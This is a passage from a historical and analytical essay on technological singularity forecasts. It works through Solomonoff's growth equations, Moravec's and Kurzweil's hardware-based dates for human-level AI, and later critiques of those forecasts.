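d(ln x)/dt = A × c

The left side of the second equation is the relative rate at which computing power per dollar improves, which is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community was halving the cost of computing about every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733 per year.

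Neither effect alone produces an infinity. If the community stayed the same size, x would double every four years forever. If the community grew but could not speed up the improvement of computers, c would also eventually grow exponentially.

To combine the equations, write the second as dx/dt = A × c × x. By the first equation, x equals (dc/dt)/R, so

dx/dt = (A/R) × c × dc/dt

Integrating both sides from the start, when c and x are both 1, gives

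x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R)

Putting this back into the first equation leaves a single equation for the size of the community:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, its growth is roughly proportional to its square, which is hyperbolic growth. The time to infinity, T, is the sum of the times that c takes to pass through every size from 1 upward, or the integral of 1/(A(c² − 1)/2 + R) from c = 1 to infinity. It has a different form for large and small budgets:

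- If R is more than A/2, or about 0.087, then T = 2 arctan(b)/(A × b), where b is the square root of 2R/A − 1.
- If R is less than A/2, then T = ln((1 + b)/(1 − b))/(A × b), where b is the square root of 1 − 2R/A.

The times that Solomonoff printed are all slightly too long, but the errors are too small to affect his argument.

| R | Exact time to infinity | Time Solomonoff printed |
|---|---|---|
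| 1 | 4.52 years | 4.62 years |
| 0.1 | 11.00 years | 11.11 years |
| 0.01 | 21.38 years | 21.51 years |

Spending a hundred times less delays the infinity point by only 17 years. When the budget is very small, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, the time human researchers would take to make computers ten times cheaper anyway. A project with less money can wait for prices to fall and then do the same work.

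Solomonoff's main example was R = 0.1. Its course looks like this:

| Years from the start | Size of community, c | Computing power per dollar, x | Time for costs to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 | 2 weeks |
| 11.0 | Infinite | Infinite | None |

The machines match the human community after a little over five years, when the total, c, reaches 2. The total then grows from 2 to 10 in the next four and a half years, from 10 to 100 in the year after that, and from 100 to infinity in about six weeks.

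### How he arrived at 2036

To turn these times into a date, Solomonoff needed the price of a machine with the computing power of a human brain, which he guessed was $10 million in 1985. He thought that at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers were responsible for advances in computer science, so ten thousand machines would more than match them. These would have cost $100 billion in 1985. At the rate he assumed, the cost of computing would fall by a factor of about a thousand in forty years, so the same machines would cost $100 million in 2025, which he took as the start of his calculation.

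He then supposed spending of ten million dollars a year. At the starting price, this would buy the equivalent of a tenth of the community each year, so R = 0.1 and the infinity point comes 11 years later, in 2036, at a total cost of about $110 million.

Solomonoff did not expect his equations to hold up to the infinity point. He wrote that infinity was "a bit high", but thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. Since c reaches 100 only six weeks before the infinity point, this more modest forecast gives almost the same date.

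The date of 2036 looks much more precise than the milestones, which give a range of 2015 to 2069, because the cost calculation leaves out the uncertainty about milestone B. It gives the date when enough hardware would be affordable, and assumes that somebody knows how to program it by then.

In two afterthoughts at the end of the paper, Solomonoff reconsidered his cost estimates. He may have underestimated the price of brain-like hardware by a factor of 3 to 10. With costs halving every four years, that would delay everything by about 6 to 13 years. But he thought he had also overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community, by at least the same factor and probably much more. Because these errors work in opposite directions, he left his figures unchanged.

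### Testing the assumptions

The result depends heavily on the second equation, which assumes that twice as many researchers improve computers twice as fast. Solomonoff took the four-year halving time from a period in which the number of people working on computers had grown enormously. If his equation were right, costs should have fallen faster and faster over that period, but he used a constant rate. Probably either extra researchers helped less than proportionately, or improvements became harder to find as the easy ones ran out. Weaker returns to extra researchers would delay the infinity, and it would disappear if each halving of costs became sufficiently harder than the last.

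Solomonoff's second afterthought supports the opposite conclusion. He argued that two scientists working mostly independently do about twice as much as one, but two who communicate very well do far more. People communicate mostly in words, which carry very little of what they are thinking. The parts of a large machine would have rapid access to everything in the others, so a machine with n times the capacity should be much more than n times as productive. This is plausible for problems that depend on combining ideas. Better communication helps less when researchers are all waiting for the same experiment, or when thousands of copies of one machine are likely to have the same idea.

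The model also has no physical limit. Solomonoff noted that computers had kept improving only because engineers had repeatedly replaced the underlying technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He expected new technologies already in sight to allow improvement by several more factors of ten. Beyond those, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". His forecast needed improvement by a factor of a thousand by 2025 and then by another factor of 8,700 to make the community a hundred times as large, which is nearly seven factors of ten in total. The last part of the curve, where most of the growth occurs, therefore relied on technologies that nobody had discovered.

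The model also leaves no time for experiments or for building factories. When c reaches 100, costs halve every two weeks, and manufacturers would have to put each improvement into production within days. We can correct for this by assuming that costs need some minimum time to halve, however many researchers there are. The model then no longer reaches infinity, but it still reaches milestone G. The table shows how long c takes to reach 100 with the spending Solomonoff assumed.

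| Shortest time in which costs can halve | Time for c to reach 100 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 10.9 years | 2035 |
| 1 year | 13.7 years | 2038 |
| 2 years | 18.5 years | 2043 |
| 4 years, so machines do not speed up progress at all | 29.7 years | 2054 |

A one-year minimum delays the hundredfold growth by less than three years. Even in the last row, where there is no feedback, a steady budget and steadily falling prices produce a community a hundred times as large by the middle of the century. Solomonoff's model therefore contains two forecasts. The first is that machines will eventually provide far more research capacity than people, which follows from cheap hardware and suitable software. The second is that this will happen abruptly, which requires the machines to speed up hardware improvement.

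The software is the most doubtful part. Solomonoff began his example in 2025 because of the price of hardware, but his own estimates for milestone B allowed the programs to be ready decades earlier or later. If they had been ready in 2005, ten thousand machines would have cost about $3.1 billion, and with ten million dollars a year the infinity would come in 2032, only about four years sooner than in his example. If the programs arrived in 2045 and hardware kept improving until then, the same yearly budget would buy the equivalent of more than three times the human community in the first year, and the infinity would follow in less than three years. In this model, a long delay in software makes the change much more sudden, because hardware is already cheap when the programs are ready.

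### A century of inventions in a year

Solomonoff was more concerned with how a research community a hundred times as large would affect society than with the infinity. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, quantum mechanics, automobiles, airplanes, space travel, fission power, fusion bombs, lasers and digital computers. A person might need years to understand any one of them. Solomonoff asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in a single year, and called the result "future shock", a phrase the writer Alvin Toffler had made popular in 1970.

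Solomonoff's equations don't quite produce a century's worth of research in one year. While c rises from 10 to 100, which takes about a year, the community does research that would take about 27 years at the original human pace. For it to do a century's worth, c would have to stay at about 100 for the whole year. That could happen if growth leveled off there, but in the equations c becomes infinite six weeks later. Twenty-seven years of new technology in one year would still be very hard to absorb.

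People had often used new technology badly even when they had plenty of time to think about it, and Solomonoff gave nuclear energy as an example. He thought nuclear weapons had neither brought security nor achieved governments' military goals, and that nuclear power in the United States had cost much more than expected.

Solomonoff hoped that the machines themselves might explain each new technology in terms people could understand. If they could not, he thought, people would be foolish to use it. Milestone B would help, because a general theory of problem solving should also lead to a better understanding of the human mind.

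The machines might also predict the results of social policies, but Solomonoff gave more attention to the difficulties. Publishing a prediction can make it false or make it true, so there may be no correct prediction to publish, or there may be several. For example, the machine might find that a prediction that many people would be hurt and a prediction that nobody would be hurt would each come true if published. It would need ethical guidelines to choose between them, or a person would have to choose. People could also bias the answers by feeding the machine selected data or asking badly framed questions. Solomonoff was not certain that people would use even very good predictions wisely.

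In 1985 Solomonoff treated the machines as trustworthy advisers, much as Good had at times. The paper does not mention the problem of the ambitious subordinate, which Solomonoff had raised 18 years earlier.

### Yudkowsky's series and Moravec's equations

Other writers later reached similar results with simpler models. In November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, proposed one on a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. Hanson (1996), in *Re*, a reply on the same list, quoted the argument. Computers double in speed every two years. If the researchers who improve them are themselves programs running on those computers, then each doubling takes two years as the researchers experience them. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the one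 after that takes half a year. The total is

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Yudkowsky concluded that computer power would go to infinity four years after researchers of this kind reached human equivalence. The four-year figure applies if the researchers move to faster computers only at the end of each doubling. If they benefited from every improvement immediately, computer power would go to infinity after about 2.9 years.

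This is purely a speed explosion, in which the researchers do not grow in number or skill and nothing costs money. Yudkowsky wrote that the essence of the singularity was that smarter beings are better at inventing still smarter ones, but added that faster hardware would be enough even without greater intelligence.

Hanson replied that computer power was not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to show that computer power doubled every two subjective years. The second objection is more serious, because the series would hold even if the researchers became no smarter, but only if the rest of the world kept up with them. If a chip factory takes two years to build, researchers who think a thousand times as fast would experience the wait as two thousand years.

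Hans Moravec wrote down a more gradual version in February 1999. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, let W stand for the world's knowledge and V for the power of computers. Each addition to knowledge multiplied the power of computers by the same factor, so that V = e^W. He then considered who produced the knowledge:

- If a constant number of people do, then dW/dt = 1, and V grows exponentially, as it had done for decades.
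- If only computers do, then dW/dt = V. The solution is V = −1/t, which becomes infinite at t = 0.
- If people and computers both do, then dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which also becomes infinite at t = 0.

Moravec considered the third case the most realistic. Long before the critical date, its growth is almost the same as ordinary exponential growth. At t = −5 the two differ by less than 1%, but at t = −0.1 computers are more than ten times as powerful as they would be with people doing all the work.

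In this third case, computers contribute as much as people when V = 1, and the infinity comes exactly one old doubling time later. In Solomonoff's main example, the machines match the human community 5.7 years before the infinity, or about 1.4 of his four-year doubling times. Yudkowsky's series reaches infinity two doubling times after human equivalence. All three models assume that research speed rises in proportion to the power or number of the machines doing it, so their similar results are not independent evidence.

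Moravec thought that V = e^W was "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of separate innovations whose effects multiply, such as a faster sorting method, a better chip layout and a smaller transistor. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching through more of it takes more computing. He therefore tried weaker rules. If computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = W, growth is exponential. If it is proportional to the square of knowledge, V = W², growth again reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec justified the square by supposing that both the power of each computer and the number of computers increase in proportion to knowledge. He was surprised that this weaker rule still produced an infinity.

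Moravec (2003) returned to the subject four years later in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looking for growth laws just faster than the ordinary exponential, dx/dt = x. The solution to dx/dt = x × (1 + ln x) is x = e^(e^t − 1), which never becomes infinite but reaches about 190 million by t = 3, compared with 20 for the exponential. The solution to dx/dt = x × (1 + ln x)² becomes infinite at t = 1.

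The two laws differ only by an extra logarithm, which no measurement of technological progress is accurate enough to detect. The difference would hardly matter in practice, because growth by a factor of 190 million would change the world about as much as a singularity would.

Readers made similar objections to Moravec's first set of equations at the time. Hal Finney, a programmer who had recently presented similar mathematics, doubted that knowledge would keep growing in proportion to total computing power. In a message quoted by Hanson (1999), he predicted diminishing returns and growing losses from coordinating so many computers and people. Solomonoff had expected the opposite because he pictured one large machine with excellent internal communication, while Finney was considering many separate ones.

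### Hall's second look at the paper

Neither of Moravec's notes mentions Solomonoff, whose paper remained obscure for a long time. His work on probability had also received little attention, according to Gács and Vitányi, until the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov began to cite it in 1968. Their memorial article does not discuss the 1985 paper, and neither does the Foresight Institute's *Ray Solomonoff 1926 2009*, an obituary by the AI and nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall, who had met Solomonoff in 2006 and corresponded with him afterward.

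Hall (2013) soon made up for the omission in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, a chapter in the memorial volume that Dowe edited, by calling Solomonoff's equations arguably the first formal mathematical model of the technological singularity. That seems fair, since von Foerster's earlier equation was about population and Good offered no equations. Hall also thought that Solomonoff's paper had very likely influenced the adoption of the name "singularity". This is doubtful, because Vinge had already used the name in print in 1983 and Solomonoff wrote of an "infinity point" instead.

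A quarter of a century after the paper, Hall judged that researchers had still reached only milestone A. He also questioned the order of the others. Engineers had built steam engines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the principles of thermodynamics, and Hall expected working AI to come before a proper theory in the same way. If so, B was not the bottleneck Solomonoff had supposed. Hall also doubted that C and D were separate achievements. People learn most of what they know from other people and from books, so a machine that could learn well by reading would already be improving itself. He thought that once a machine had reached E, F and G would depend mainly on how much computing power people could afford.

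Hall saw computing as only one of many feedback loops in technology. Most of the others involve physical steps, such as making equipment for chip factories or transporting raw materials, and any of these could become a bottleneck if the rest sped up. He also objected that the model would use infinite physical resources in a finite time. This objection applies to his own summary, in which each shorter round of progress costs the same amount, but not to Solomonoff's equations, in which spending per year is constant and only the computing power per dollar becomes infinite.

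Hall looked for evidence of feedback in the American semiconductor industry. Over about 15 years, its yearly output had stayed near $75 billion and its research spending near $12.75 billion, while the number of employees outside production had fallen from 93,000 to 62,000. Yet computing power per dollar had grown faster than exponentially. Hall attributed much of this to software that helped engineers design chips, which is a modest version of the loop in Solomonoff's equations. But Hall also noted that the industry had expanded considerably in Asia over the same period. The worldwide effort behind the improvement was therefore growing, which weakens the evidence for feedback.

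Hall's figures also provide a check on Solomonoff's costs. On Hall's curve, the cost of computing fell by a factor of 152,000 between 1985 and 2011, while at Solomonoff's rate it would have fallen by a factor of only about 90. But Hall also thought that matching a brain would take about 100 trillion operations per second, which on his curve would have cost several hundred billion dollars in 1985, not Solomonoff's ten million. Solomonoff's figures imply a price of $10,000 for the computing power of one brain in 2025, and Hall expected it to cost $1,000 in 2026. The estimates are close because Solomonoff's two errors nearly cancel out, which suggests that luck played a large part.

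Hall predicted a change in the rate of economic growth rather than an infinity. He applied von Neumann's idea of a critical level of complexity to societies. Small isolated societies, such as that of aboriginal Tasmania, had lost technologies even though their members were as intelligent as anyone else. Hall inferred that the level needed for sustained progress was nearer to F, a whole research community, than to E, a single human-level machine. On this view, Good's first machine would need many others, and an economy that could use their inventions, to start an explosion.

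Hall expected machines to learn from ordinary written material by about 2020, or in the 2020s, and to become productive scientists and engineers within another decade. Manufacturing would have to improve at a similar pace. Annual economic growth might then rise from about 5% to between 70% and 100%. This change would take around ten years and probably begin in the 2030s or 2040s.

Hall also disagreed with Vinge about how strange the result would be. He believed that a thousand machines thinking a thousand times as fast as people would discover only what people could have understood, given enough centuries, even if the machines seemed like a superhuman mind. They would follow the path human science would have taken, but faster.

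## Dates from computer hardware: Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil based their forecasts on the price of a computer as powerful as a human brain, a figure Solomonoff had needed only to decide when his equations would start to apply. Both men estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain. They then charted how much computing power a fixed sum of money had bought in the past and extended the line to find the year in which it would reach that estimate.

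The arithmetic is short. Let B be the brain's computing power, C the computing power that the chosen budget buys today, and D the time in which that amount doubles. Then

years to wait = D × log₂(B/C)

If the budget now buys a thousandth of the computing power of a human brain, that power has to double ten times to match the brain, which takes twenty years at a doubling time of two years. This calculation predicts only when the hardware will be available. Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil thought hardware would become intelligent by itself, and they had different ideas about where the programs would come from.

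### Moravec's first estimates

Moravec came to the question through robotics. As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, he was programming a vehicle to steer around obstacles with a television camera. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) complained that even an efficient program needed several minutes for each picture, so a single test could take hours. He thought AI researchers' computers were far too slow and that the researchers had stopped admitting it.

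Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated the shortfall in computing power in two ways. The first compared a computer with the visual system. The eye handles about ten pictures a second, each with about a million points, and the visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on a picture, such as finding edges. The visual system therefore performs about 10,000 such operations a second. A PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec reduced this figure to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

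His second method used the whole brain. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. A PDP-10 could process about ten million at most. He called the gap a factor of a million, although his figures give about four million.

Moravec noted that the cost of an electronic component had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. He expected it to fall a hundredfold in the next five years, as microprocessors reached a mass market, and tenfold in the five after that. A million small computers, each nearly as powerful as a PDP-10, would have cost $1 billion in 1976, so by 1986 the equivalent would cost $1 million.

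Two years later, Moravec (1978) was more cautious. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, he estimated that a human-equivalent machine would require 10,000 supercomputers and cost $100 billion, falling to $10 million in twenty years at the usual rate of decline. He also gave a date of 2010 for "truly smart machines", based on the pace of evolution. Evolution had taken about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, the same again to reach simple vertebrates, and the same again to reach people. Engineers had needed only thirty years to get from electronic switches to computers, and another thirty to reach the half-intelligent programs he expected by 1980, so he allowed thirty more for the last step. Good had made a similar inference from evolution in 1962.

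John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, doubted the conclusion. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. He thought existing computers could reach human level if somebody programmed them well enough, but he allowed that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

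### From the retina to the whole brain

By the mid-1980s Moravec wanted a firmer estimate. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that he started again from the retina, because scientists knew what it computes and robotics researchers had written programs that do roughly the same thing. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the calculation in its final form:

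1. Each of the million fibers in the optic nerve reports an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes ten million reports.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one such report, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion instructions per second.

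In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had done the last step by counting neurons instead of comparing volumes, which gave 10 trillion. He later switched to volumes because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

He found some support for the new figure in chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 trillion instructions per second to do the same, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third might also have seemed plausible if Deep Blue had needed ten times the power.

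| Year of forecast | Computing power of a brain, operations per second | When a machine would match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About a trillion | 1986, for $1 million |
| 1978 | About a trillion | About 2000, for $10 million |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | Before 2010 for $10 million; by 2030 for $1,000 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | In the 2020s, for $1,000 |

Moravec's predicted date for a $1,000 machine to match the human brain hardly changed between 1988 and 1998, even though his estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold, because falling computing prices offset the increase. According to Moravec, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s.

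Moravec expected intelligent robots to arrive later than the hardware. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he predicted that from 2000 to 2010 robots would have roughly the brainpower of a reptile. In the 2010s they would learn, in the 2020s they would rehearse tasks in simulation, and in the 2030s they would reason. Programmers would develop these abilities in roughly the order animals had evolved them. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that the first real rivals to human intelligence would arrive in 2050.

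Moravec also used hardware to explain why earlier forecasts had failed. From 1960 to 1990, general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold, but the typical AI program still ran at about a million instructions per second. The number of researchers kept growing, and each got a cheaper machine instead of a faster one. In his view, AI had spent thirty years at the level of an insect, and progress resumed once researchers' computers began to double in power every year.

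In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) replied that Moravec had taken his examples from chess, vision and speech. Hanson said many researchers had avoided these problems because they knew they needed fast computers, and had instead chosen problems limited by how much a program knew, where a faster machine might not help. He also asked whether Moravec's theory implied that laboratories should fire most of their researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

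In Moravec's example, if 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would succeed in year 20, ten researchers who spent the same money on supercomputers would have enough computing power in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could get through enough trial and error by then, and so conceded that computing power was not the only limit. Hanson pointed out that the model still needed an estimate of how many trials the job would take. Moravec had only a very loose estimate, based on evolution.

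### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil, an inventor known for a machine that reads printed text aloud to blind people, extended a similar chart to more kinds of technology. Most people knew the trend as Moore's law, the observation that engineers keep fitting more components onto a chip by shrinking them. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), Kurzweil called Moore's law the latest of five "paradigms" to drive the same growth, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

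He argues that each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design, so the technology's price falls exponentially. He calls this general pattern the "law of accelerating returns." Solomonoff and Moravec had put this kind of feedback into equations, but Kurzweil relied mostly on the charts. He compared the trend to the behavior of a gas, which physicists can predict well even though they cannot predict the path of a single molecule. The comparison is generous, because nobody has derived Kurzweil's trend from the behavior of engineers the way physicists can derive the gas laws from the motion of molecules.

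In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil also held that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A rate that doubles every ten years actually adds up to about 15,000 years of progress over the century, but the difference hardly affects his point.

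Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity from the number of connections between neurons. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he described a hundred trillion connections working at once, each performing about 200 operations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By 2005 he was using 10^16 as enough to reproduce what every region of the brain does. He noted that some estimates were a hundred times lower, as Moravec's was. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second by 2020.

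Kurzweil expected human-level AI nine years after that, because he thought the software would take longer. Brain scanners were doubling in resolution about every year, and he thought researchers would have working models of every region of the brain by the mid-2020s. They could then use the brain's methods to build a machine that passes the Turing test, in which judges question a person and a machine by text and try to tell which is which. He had already predicted this for 2029 in a 1999 book, and he made a bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor.

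### How he arrived at 2045

By Kurzweil's reckoning, machines will match people well before the singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation behind the later date:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second, and the world will spend about $1 trillion a year on computers. Each year's new machines will then match all human brains combined.
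3. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26, so each year's new machines will be a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

Kurzweil judged that the events of the early 2030s would not change human intelligence profoundly enough to count as the singularity, but that those of the mid-2040s would. He "set" the date at 2045, and nothing in his equations becomes infinite that year. AI Impacts found it unclear why a factor of a billion should bring a disruptive transformation when a factor of one would not. A factor of a billion makes some sense as an upper limit, since it is hard to imagine that much machine intelligence leaving society unchanged, but an upper limit doesn't show when the change will happen.

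The date also depends on very fast growth. Computing per dollar would have to double about every five months to increase a billionfold between 2032 and 2045. In 2005 Kurzweil put the doubling time at about a year, so he needed it to get shorter. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, which works out to one doubling every 16 months. The table starts from his figures for the early 2030s and keeps yearly spending constant.

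| Each year's new computers, compared with all human brains | Date at the pace Kurzweil needed in 2005 | Date if computing per dollar doubles every 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2032 | 2032 |
| A thousand times | 2036 | 2045 |
| A million times | 2041 | 2059 |
| A billion times | 2045 | 2072 |

At the slower pace, the machines built in 2045 would be a thousand times as powerful as all human brains, rather than a billion times. Kurzweil could reasonably call that a singularity too, so the date depends little on the calculation.

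Kurzweil kept both 2029 and 2045 in his 2024 book but described the second event differently. In 2005 he had described it as the point at which machines that redesign themselves improve too fast for unenhanced people to follow. In the 2024 book, people merge with AI by connecting their brains to computers elsewhere, which extends their minds "many millions-fold". A millionfold gain for each person is a much lower threshold than a billion times all human intelligence. He also wrote that he uses "singularity" as a metaphor and that "exponential growth does not imply infinity".

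### How far an error moves the date

Because the method uses a logarithm, even a large error in estimating the brain's power changes the predicted date by a limited amount. The table shows the delay if the brain is more powerful than the forecaster assumed.

| Error in the brain estimate | Doubling every year | Every 16 months | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 years | 4 years | 7 years |
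| 1,000 times | 10 years | 13 years | 20 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 years | 27 years | 40 years |

This makes the method more robust than it looks, provided that the doubling continues. Kurzweil's brain estimate was a hundred times Moravec's later one, but with yearly doubling that shifts the date by less than seven years. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, who commented on Moravec's 1998 paper alongside Hanson, also arrived at 10^16, by counting signals between small columns of cells in the cortex. He warned that the retina may be a poor sample of the brain because it is unusually orderly and highly optimized. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical but thought the error could go either way. He also objected to counting signals, since one arrangement might need many more signals than another to produce the same result.

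The predicted date depends as much on the assumed budget as on the estimate of the brain's computing power. A $1,000 machine needs 10,000 times as much computing per dollar as a $10 million one, which takes about 27 more years if computing per dollar doubles every two years. Moravec chose $1,000 because he thought a machine that did a person's work had to cost less than the person. He saw no reason to tie up a $20 million supercomputer "to develop one ersatz-human" when millions of inexpensive real ones were available.

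Others who used the method arrived at similar dates. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version of Vinge's essay, reports that most participants at the 1992 workshop on thinking machines accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware was ten to forty years from matching the brain. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) compares several estimates of the brain's computing power with hardware trends and argues that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. Since these forecasts share a method and much of their data, their agreement adds little evidence that the dates are right.

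### Growth curves and milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis attacked the charts in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long, and that a population or a new product usually follows an S-curve and levels off at a ceiling. The early part of an S-curve is hard to tell apart from an exponential. Its growth rate is only 1% below that of a true exponential when the quantity has reached 1% of its ceiling, and only 10% below at 10% of the ceiling.

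Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve but thought that a new one takes over as the old one levels off, so overall growth stays exponential. The history of chips gives this view some support. Moravec recalled that in the mid-1970s many experienced engineers wrote that circuits could not get much smaller, because of overheating, stray impurities and the wavelength of the light used to make them. Manufacturers then solved these problems with methods that research laboratories already had, and progress sped up. Still, the past succession of five technologies does not guarantee that a sixth will follow, and growth across a series of S-curves can also level off.

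Modis also questioned Kurzweil's chart of milestones, which runs from the origin of life to the personal computer, with shorter and shorter gaps between events. Choosing the events is a matter of judgment, and people remember recent ones in much more detail. Kurzweil had tried to avoid this bias by combining 15 lists from different authors, including Modis, but different authors can share the same bias. If everyone divides the past so that each event is half as old as the one before, at 8,000 years ago, 4,000, 2,000 and so on, the gaps shrink steadily toward the present. A chart drawn the same way in 1900 would have shown the same pattern. The milestones are therefore weak evidence of acceleration, though Kurzweil's calculation of 2045 relies on computer prices instead.

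### Understanding the brain

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute, accepted for the sake of argument that the hardware would arrive. In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the software would not arrive on schedule, because it required a scientific understanding of human thought. They described a "complexity brake", in which the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need to make further progress. Understanding would therefore advance slowly and irregularly, even if brain scanners improved quickly.

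Kurzweil replied within days that Allen and Greaves had overestimated the brain's complexity. He argued that the compressed human genome contains about 50 million bytes of information, perhaps half of it concerning the brain, so the brain's design must consist largely of patterns repeated many times. Moravec had made a similar point in 1998, noting that the genome has only a few billion bits to specify 100 billion neurons.

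This argument limits how long the instructions can be, but not how hard it is to understand what they produce. A short computer program can behave in ways that take mathematicians decades to explain, and a brain also gets much of its content from experience. AI Impacts identified how fast scientists' understanding grows as a key point of disagreement, and thought that settling it would require better measures of progress in neuroscience. It also noted that Kurzweil had never compared the growth of understanding and hardware in years, so his argument did not show that the two would be ready at the same time.

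### What large neural networks changed

In 2012 a neural network trained on two graphics processors won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies began training much larger ones. Over the next decade, the computing used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, growing about a millionfold. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every 16 months, cheaper computing accounts for a factor of only about 180. Most of the rest came from spending far more on each run.

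Moravec had not expected anyone to spend so much, although his 1998 paper explained why someone might. He wrote that large computers at a factory would train programs, which manufacturers could then copy into any number of cheaper robots. A company that copies a program millions of times can afford to train it on a very expensive machine. The $1,000 budget was therefore the wrong basis for predicting when the first capable systems would appear. It may be more relevant to when many people can afford to run them.

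Matching the brain's estimated computing power was not enough by itself to produce human-level AI. Kurzweil described a Google cloud system that performed about 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second in 2023. That is 2,600 times his own estimate for the brain and 260,000 times Moravec's, yet the best programs of 2023 fell well short of human ability in many areas.

For a program that learns, the total computing used in training may be a better measure than speed. A brain running at 10^14 operations a second performs about 10^23 in thirty years, or about 10^25 using Kurzweil's figure. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used comparisons of this kind in a 2020 forecast. According to a wiki article titled *Hans Moravec*, Yudkowsky objected that Moravec had used the same method in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. Moravec's book, however, gave 2010 as the date for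 a sufficiently powerful supercomputer.

The networks learned to translate, answer questions and write programs from huge collections of text, without anyone first working out how the brain does these things. This counts against Allen and Greaves, who thought that such software had to wait for a science of human thought. It also counts against the way Kurzweil expected to get the software, though in his reply to Allen he had mentioned Watson, an IBM program that drew its knowledge from reading documents. Moravec's view fits these results best. He had written in 1998 that as computers grew faster, learning programs would set the details better than "overburdened programmers" could. Large enough networks did learn, by reading, much of the knowledge that Hanson thought would be the bottleneck.

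## The movement around the singularity and how outsiders saw it

Moravec and Kurzweil reached most of their readers through popular books. Much of the early argument about the singularity took place in a far smaller group, on a mailing list that enthusiasts for future technology started in 1991. Some of its members later founded organizations. By 2008, engineers, AI researchers and scholars of religion outside the movement had begun to examine the idea.

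### From a mailing list to an institute

The list belonged to the Extropians, a group that formed around Max More in California in the late 1980s. They took their name from "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy, and hoped to use technology to overcome aging, death and the limits of the human mind. This hope is central to transhumanism, the wider movement they belonged to. Hanson, Finney and Sandberg took part in the list's discussions.

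The Extropians used "singularity" in a sense most later writers would not recognize. Yudkowsky (2007) recalled that their old FAQ defined it as "the time when technological development will be at its fastest", just before it starts to slow down. This is the midpoint of an S-curve, where growth has reached half its ceiling. He objected that this was only a definition, with no supporting argument and no consequences.

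Yudkowsky had posted his 1996 series on this list. In essays over the next few years, he urged people to bring about the singularity as soon as possible, because delay would mean more suffering and death. In 2000 he and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. He assumed at first that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right on its own. He soon abandoned this assumption, and the institute shifted its focus to the dangers of the machines it had hoped to build.

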